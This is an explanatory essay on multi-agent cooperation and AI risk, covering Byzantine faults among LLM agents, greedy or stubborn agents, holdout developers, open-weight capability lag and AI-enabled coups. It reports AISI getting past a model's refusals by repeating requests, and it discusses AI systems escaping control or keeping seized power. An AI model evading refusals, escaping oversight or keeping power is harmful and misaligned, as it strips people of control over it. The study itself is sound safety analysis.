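The models may also coordinate well because they learned from similar text. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, so it had probably not memorised solutions, but models may still share assumptions that their users lack. Developers can reduce the risk of mismatched assumptions by telling the agent what its partners expect. In Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. When the model was given a written description of those conventions, its programs scored 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

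### Agreeing when one member lies

A group may also contain a member that malfunctions or lies. The hardest case is a Byzantine fault, in which a component behaves arbitrarily, including by sending different false messages to different partners. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, if members can't sign their messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f faulty ones, so fewer than a third can be faulty.

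A group of three is too small to tolerate even one liar. Suppose a dispatcher orders two delivery robots, A and B, to go or to wait, and each robot tells the other what it heard. Honest robots must do the same thing, and must obey the dispatcher if the dispatcher is honest. A hears "go", but B reports having heard "wait". If B is the liar, A must go. If the dispatcher is the liar and gave them different orders, A sees the same messages, so it goes in that case too. But B has then heard "wait" from the dispatcher and "go" from A, so by the same reasoning it waits, and the two honest robots disagree.

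Adding a third robot, for a total of four members, solves the problem. Each robot has the order it heard and reports from the other two, and follows the majority. If one robot lies, each of the other two still has two true messages out of three. If the dispatcher lies, all three robots are honest and share the same three messages, so they reach the same decision. This takes nine messages instead of three, even when nobody lies. Tolerating two faulty members takes seven members and another round of messages. If nobody can forge a signature, three members are enough to tolerate one liar, because the robots can show each other the dispatcher's contradictory orders.

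Language models can fail to agree even when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number and gave a reason, and everyone saw all the proposals. The group succeeded if all honest agents settled on a single number that one of them had started with. No agent had a stake in which number the group chose.

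Only 41.6% of 600 runs without faulty agents succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of 16 agents succeeded less often than groups of 4. When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four faulty agents to eight honest ones, success became rarer, even though the faulty agents had to send everyone the same message. Most failures happened because the honest agents ran out of time, and few because they settled on a bad number.

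Both models are small and well behind the current best. Chirra and colleagues mention a recent breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in which about 10,000 AI agents worked together. So the percentages are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. Designers also don't have to depend on the models for this step. If no agents are faulty, a line of ordinary code that picks the lowest number proposed would end the game in one round. If some are faulty, the models can still write the proposals while conventional software with a proven guarantee handles the agreement.

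Such a guarantee ensures that members agree, but they may agree on a bad answer. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent therefore judges the answers it receives, discards those it doubts and refines its own. It judges them by their content rather than the sender's stated confidence, because a faulty agent can lie about its confidence too.

How a group divides its work also affects how far an error spreads. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) describes experiments that inserted mistakes into agents' work on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could also consult each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge one another's work, and adding an inspector to review and correct messages, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.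 A hierarchy is presumably a weaker defence when the faulty agent is at the top.

### One greedy newcomer and a stubborn minority

A member can also harm a group by taking more than its share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. The agents can talk to one another, and each decides how much to take. Even the best model kept the resource from running out in fewer than 54% of runs, and most models failed in all or nearly all runs. When a greedy newcomer joined, the agents' shares became more unequal, and in some cases cooperation collapsed.

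A hypothetical example shows why a single newcomer can have this effect. Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tons. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If one of them is a newcomer that takes 30 tons, and the other four still take 10 each, 30 tons remain and grow to 60. The next month the agents try to take 70 tons again, which empties the lake.

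The other four could save the lake by cutting their catch to 5 tons each, but the newcomer would then get 60% of the fish and have no reason to stop. If they retaliated by taking 30 tons each, the lake would be empty in the first month. Excluding the newcomer would work better, since the four could then take 12.5 tons each. An agent can refuse to help one bad partner without hurting anyone else, but overusing a shared resource in retaliation hurts everyone who depends on it, so agents that share one need a penalty that falls only on the offender.

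Some agents take too much of a shared resource because they don't predict that it will shrink. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that tells each agent the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. This reminder is easy to add, but it can't be expected to stop an agent that already predicts the shrinkage and takes too much anyway. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites later work that tried sanctions, reputations and elected leaders in groups of language models.

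A minority can also change a group's habits just by refusing to adapt. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), pairs of agents tried to choose the same name for something, guided by their memories of earlier rounds. The researchers started with groups of 24 or 48 agents that all used one name, then added a committed minority that always used another. They increased the size of this minority to find the point at which the majority switched. They counted a convention as overturned once pairs again chose the same name in at least 95% of recent interactions (69 of the last 72 in a group of 24).

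The groups were also biased, because interactions between agents amplified their slight individual preferences for one name. A minority pushing for the favoured name should therefore need fewer members than one pushing against it. A test that starts from only one convention could badly misjudge how easily a minority can sway a group.

The self-play agent in the ring-shaped kitchen behaved like a committed minority of one, and people gave way to it. An agent trained to follow any partner would likewise follow a stubborn or malicious one, so it needs some rules that no partner can change, such as limits on what it may spend or disclose.

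### What precautions cost when everyone cooperates

Some precautions reduce performance only slightly. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues combined self-play with advice from a program that knew the human conventions. The resulting agents scored 24.3 with their own copies, compared with 24.5 for agents trained by self-play alone, and did far better with the bots that stood in for people. In the number game, by contrast, telling Qwen3-14B agents that a faulty agent might be present cut their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% when every agent was honest.

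Conditional cooperation means cooperating only with partners who have cooperated themselves. It protects an agent from exploitation, but a single mistake can start a cycle of retaliation. Suppose two agents each copy the other's last move, and each does the opposite of what it intends 1% of the time. In the long run, each agent cooperates on only half its moves. If both forgive a refusal one time in three, they cooperate on about 97% of their moves, but a partner who never cooperates also gets their help about a third of the time.

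Sanctions have a similar problem with false accusations. In the invented lake, the newcomer gains 20 tons by taking 30 instead of 10. If monitors catch this half the time, the fine must exceed 40 tons to make cheating unprofitable. If they also wrongly fine each honest agent 40 tons in 2% of months, that agent loses an average of 0.8 tons a month, or 8% of its catch. Sharing out the fines would return most of that loss, but somebody would still have to pay for the monitoring and settle disputes.

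A safe fallback, such as stopping when a partner does something inexplicable, causes more needless delays as groups grow. If an agent wrongly stops once in every 1,000 steps, a job of 100 steps has about a 10% chance of a needless stop. If ten agents work on the job and any of them can halt it, the chance is about 63%. Letting each agent pause only its own part would reduce the delays, if the others can safely carry on.

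Fallbacks can also block each other. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving agent by self-play and tested it in a simulator among cars that drove differently. Sometimes the agent pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both braked in time, but neither then cleared the way.

### From games to real partners

The same driving research shows how misleading success in self-play can be. According to Sisask and colleagues, an earlier system called Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometers between collisions or departures from the road. But the other cars in that simulation came from the same training, so the figure is little evidence of how well the system would drive among people.

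One driving agent learned some customs of the road but not others. It had no reward for stopping at stop signs, and stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations reviewed, there was no vehicle it needed to deal with, but in 14% its failure to stop created danger. Such an agent could surprise people who expect every car to stop. *SPACeR* (2025) tries to prevent this kind of drift from human customs by rewarding its agent during self-play for driving as a model of human drivers would.

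Games also make cooperation unusually easy. Strouse and colleagues paid their players 10 cents for every soup, so both partners wanted the same thing, and each game lasted a minute. In real work, people have other goals, and they have months to learn an agent's weaknesses, much as drivers may learn to exploit a cautious robotaxi. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that even in Overcooked, agents generally score lower with people than with other agents, partly because players differ in experience. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their scores as evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world.

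The average number of soups is also a poor measure of safety, which often depends on rare disasters. The 114 people in Strouse and colleagues' study played about 2,280 games. Even if they had played them all with one agent and none had gone badly wrong, the true rate of disasters could be as high as 1 in 760 games, at 95% confidence. These experiments are better suited to finding weaknesses, such as an agent that always waits at the same pot. Deliberately awkward players would be especially useful for that. Carroll and colleagues had some but left them out of the main results.

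## People and AI developers who do not cooperate

An agent in a game can stop dealing with a bad partner, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help, or of an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. If most developers learn to prevent such disasters, the few that take less care may account for most of the remaining danger. There is less evidence for this than for cars or aircraft because no disaster on that scale has happened. The case rests on simple models and measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread.

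### Twenty developers

Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If 19 of them cut their risk to 0.01% and the last changes nothing, the chance falls to about 1.2%, and the holdout accounts for 84% of the remaining risk.

| | Chance of a disaster per year | Last developer's share |
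|---|---|---|
| All 20 at 1% | 18.2% | 5% |
| 19 at 0.01%, the last at 1% | 1.2% | 84% |
| The same, plus a 1% risk from a flaw that the 19 share | 2.2% | 46% |
| All 20 at 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |

The holdout's share of the harm grew only because the other developers improved, as in the share formula for road traffic. Bringing the holdout up to the safer standard would have cut the yearly risk by 0.8 percentage points at the start, and would cut it by 1.0 points now. That benefit has barely changed, but little else is left to fix, since making the other 19 developers perfectly safe would remove only another 0.2 points. The holdout is therefore the dominant risk, both in its share of the harm and in how much harm could be avoided by fixing it, provided that someone can get it to change.

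Over ten years, the chance of a disaster is 87% if nobody improves, 11% if all but one do, and 2% if everyone does.

The third row allows for a common-cause failure. If the 19 careful developers all rely on the same safety method, and that method has a 1% chance per year of failing disastrously, the holdout accounts for less than half the risk. The example also assumes every developer's systems are equally powerful. A holdout that trails the leaders is less dangerous for now, but it may later reach the same capabilities with weaker precautions.

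### Weak links and mistaken judgments

Safety from such disasters is a public good, so everyone benefits from it, whoever provides it. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, as when each landowner on an island builds a stretch of sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one missile and a single hit is enough.

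AI safety involves all three rules. Accident risks roughly add up, as in the example of 20 developers, so each developer's improvement helps about equally whatever the others do. Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with an attack can try every model and use the one with the weakest safeguards, so better safeguards on the other 19 hardly slow him down. Discovering a vaccine is closer to best-shot, because one capable team can do it for everyone.

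The rule affects who is willing to contribute. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, people free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. This makes sense because, under the weakest-link rule, a landowner who neglects his stretch of wall floods his own fields too. But this incentive works only if everyone wants the wall. A developer that considers the danger imaginary, or expects to profit from moving faster, has no such reason to contribute.

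A group can also fail when everyone in it means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several altruistic agents, any of whom can take a step that affects them all. If each acts on personal judgment, somebody takes the step more often than is best for the group. Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each of 20 developers has a 10% chance of believing the opposite. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one releases it is 88%. If they decided by majority vote, the chance of release would be less than one in a million.

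Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages acting alone. Agents can follow it by pooling their evidence, giving weight to the fact that others have held back, or deferring to a group decision. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to treat the curse as a flaw that affects all agents. An agent who knows about the problem can allow for it. Suppose release is as likely to be good as bad beforehand, and each developer judges correctly 90% of the time. If one developer judges release to be good and two judge it to be bad, the odds are nine to one that it is bad. The developer in favour would hold back if they knew of the other two judgments, but commercial rivals may not share their judgments.

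The curse applies when one agent can act alone and the others cannot undo the result. When every agent has a veto, one mistaken agent can instead block a good action. If a good safety standard needs the consent of all 20 developers and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the standard fails 88% of the time. Requiring agreement is therefore a good rule for irreversible releases but a poor one for adopting precautions.

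The right remedy depends on why a developer does not cooperate. A developer that lacks money or expertise needs help, and one that has misjudged the danger needs better information. Neither remedy will do much to change the behavior of a developer that understands the danger and accepts it.

### Obedient AI and human error

An AI that does exactly what its users ask may still be unsafe, because its users may ask for the wrong things. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has called this a human safety problem. He starts from two known weaknesses of machine learning. A system can behave badly under conditions it wasn't trained on, and people can design inputs that fool it.

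Dai sees no reason to assume that human values lack similar weaknesses. People formed those values in a world where individuals had limited power and most changes came slowly. An obedient AI could give its users so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development could not keep up. This could happen without anyone intending harm.

Other people's AI systems could also corrupt someone's values on purpose. Defending against this may be harder than doing it. A developer can easily measure whether an AI has changed someone's mind, and so can train it to change minds, but measuring whether the change was for the better is much harder.

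If Dai is right, once AI systems reliably obey people, errors in human judgment would cause the largest share of the remaining harm. A government could restrain many careless users today. But nobody knows which institutions would guide human values well over the long run, so there is no obvious authority to take over the decisions.

The argument is an analogy between people and machine-learning systems, and nobody has tested it directly. Microsoft's phishing trial showed that people can defer too much to a machine, but not that their values would change. People also have protections that a single trained model lacks, because they argue with one another and can reverse many of their decisions. But those protections work best when change is slow, and Dai expects that with AI it no longer will be.

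One response is to make AI systems wiser as well as obedient. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled* suggests, among other approaches, preparing them to reason about difficult philosophical questions when the stakes are high. According to the essay, its most valuable approaches are the least tractable. Someone must also decide which instructions are foolish enough for an AI to resist. If the developer decides, its errors could affect every user at once.

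### How long defenders have before a capability spreads

A careless or malicious person can get a powerful model without training one, because some developers release open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The delay between the best closed models and open-weight models of similar ability roughly measures how long defenders have to prepare.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. The tests included 70 tasks on specific skills, such as finding flaws in websites, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the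 lag had been 6 to 10 months.

Other measures produce different results. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a public closed model first reached it. Epoch AI tracks its own similar comparisons in *Open-weight models*, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise Epoch AI's results on hacking in *The Epoch Brief*. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

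| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking tests, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Hacking index, October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart) | 6–7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

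The longer lag on private tests suggests that public tests make open models look better than they are, perhaps because similar questions end up in the models' training data. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes. That would give defenders more time, but only if the developers warned them.

Developers of closed models can monitor users, ban them and withdraw a model. Developers who release a model's weights lose these options, and users can often remove the remaining safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI could get past the refusals by repeating the request. A long run on the simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with about $85 with a closed model, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

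Developers that release open-weight models may still take safety precautions. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Cutting the data may be harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because there is less dangerous knowledge to recover. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model, whose weights came out in November, matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks. The cut may have reduced its hacking ability, but it still had a great deal.

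A lag of four to seven months is long enough to install most patches, but Verizon's records showed that organisations often fail to finish installing them. The lag is far too short to replace old hospital equipment or build vaccine factories.

The time can also be much shorter for a particular flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Publishing a fix can therefore show attackers where the flaw is while users are still waiting for the update.

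### Bringing holdouts in or shutting them out

Paying a holdout to improve may be worthwhile for everyone else. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows in a mathematical model that lowering even one member's costs benefits the whole group. Leading AI companies could apply this by giving their safety tools to weaker competitors. Paying only whichever developer joins last would be a mistake, because it would give every developer a reason to wait.

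Rival governments may also share some interests. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue explore whether their countries could coordinate against misuse of AI by groups that neither government controls. Such coordination would be useful even if the two countries kept competing over the most advanced systems.

Threats are another way to influence a holdout. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage such projects. This might work against a known government with a large data centre, though it could also start a wider conflict. It would not stop someone with a downloaded model and a few computers.

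To prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals, the three propose restricting access. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of dangerous models, and safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, objects that these restrictions cannot last. The most advanced models cost more and more to train, but the cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls quickly. Suppose training a model that can help a novice attack a power grid costs $100 million, and the cost falls tenfold each year. After four years it would cost $10,000, and a government that wanted to stop anyone from training one would have to watch a large part of the population.

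The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Toner's point. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* notes that limiting their spread took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The limits were at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Copying a file requires no such scarce material. Toner thinks chip controls are more realistic for the most advanced systems, because training them may take hundreds of thousands of chips.

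Restrictions also need political support. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), US policymakers debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Mozilla favours open models, so its account is not neutral. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but the framework reportedly did not cover open ones.

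### Preparing before the capability spreads

Toner proposes using the time before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to make society harder to hurt. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Better forecasts make the buffer start earlier, and limited restrictions make it end later. For example, if testers can foresee a capability six months before the first closed model has it, and open-weight models follow five months after that, defenders have eleven months to prepare instead of five.

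Her suggestions include helping operators of power and water systems improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She offers them as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a broader case for such measures to complement limits on what AI systems can do.

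Hardening systems helps even when nobody knows who the holdout is. A patched system is safer against criminals, hostile states and escaped AI agents. But hardening also depends on the organizations that are slowest to act, such as hospitals with old equipment, so it can itself become a weakest-link problem.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive within a few years. A new technique might also suddenly make models people have already downloaded much more capable. She also doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that seize control for themselves, because people have no experience with machines more capable than humans.

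Safe AI can speed up the preparation. A strong model can find flaws before attackers do, as the Firefox repairs showed. Open models can also help. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos, a critic, replies that criminals can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

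A wave of critical software flaws disclosed in autumn 2026 provided a partial test. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view of the risks but took reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. That is plausible for software, which people can repair after an attack, but it offers little reassurance about pathogens, which may spread before anyone has a vaccine.

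### People who can refuse

People left in a mostly automated system can also be the last obstacle to someone who controls the machines. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders. If AI systems could do this work, a small group might take power without persuading anyone else to help. The paper considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try, even in established democracies.

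Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officials, each of whom would independently refuse it 30% of the time. The order gets through 2.8% of the time. If software that always obeys replaces nine of the officials, the order gets through 70% of the time. An accident report might never show what the nine officials had prevented, because people who expect a refusal may not give the order.

Officials are not fully independent of one another. They can all fear the same ruler, and many have carried out terrible orders. But if they are even partly independent, removing them takes away a safeguard. AI systems could also refuse illegal orders, and might do so more reliably than frightened people. However, thousands of copies of the same system would probably all refuse or all comply, and whoever controls their training could change how every copy responds.

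A coup that relies on AI might also end with the AI in charge. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time. An AI with its own aims could then keep the power it had seized for them.

People can lose this check without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even gradual progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, the state and other institutions to the point of existential catastrophe. These institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and military service. A company that replaces its staff, or a government that taxes machines instead of wages, may have less reason to listen to people, even though each replacement could make sense on its own.

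*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or political unrest might instead slow AI development and give people time to respond. Whether they could still respond would depend on how much power they had already given up.

### What the two sides disagree about

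A person could reasonably believe both that one reckless developer might cause a disaster and that a small group with obedient machines might seize power. People disagree about which danger is greater and whether reducing one would make the other worse.

Whether additional people raise or lower the risk of a harmful act depends on how many people the act requires. Each additional person who could release a pathogen alone adds to the risk, but a coup that needs the help of a thousand people becomes less likely as more of them might refuse. AI makes both dangers worse by letting fewer people do what once took many. A policy can therefore limit who has dangerous tools and still preserve people's ability to refuse orders.

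The two aims conflict when stopping holdouts requires an authority with great power. In the example of 20 developers, such an authority could remove about 1 percentage point of risk per year by making the last developer comply. If its powers added more than 1 point to the yearly chance of an equally bad seizure of power, the world would be less safe. Nobody can estimate either number with much confidence, so people's views on such an authority tend to depend on how far they trust governments and AI companies. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend people who act without general consent.

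Evidence about defence could narrow the disagreement. If defenders can keep repairing the damage from widely available models, there is less reason to accept a powerful central authority. If a single attack could kill millions before anyone could respond, the case for strict control is much stronger, at least for the tools needed for that attack. Reliable ways to check what an AI system is loyal to would make a powerful authority less dangerous.

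Davidson and colleagues recommend such checks, along with wider access to the most advanced systems and government purchases from several independent suppliers. Although wider access may create more potential holdouts, the example suggests that the number of developers matters much less than how careful they are. Adding five developers with a yearly risk of 0.01% each raises the total risk by only 0.05 percentage points, while adding one with a 1% risk raises it by about one point. Having several careful developers could therefore limit the concentration of power without adding much accident risk, if outsiders can tell which developers are careful.
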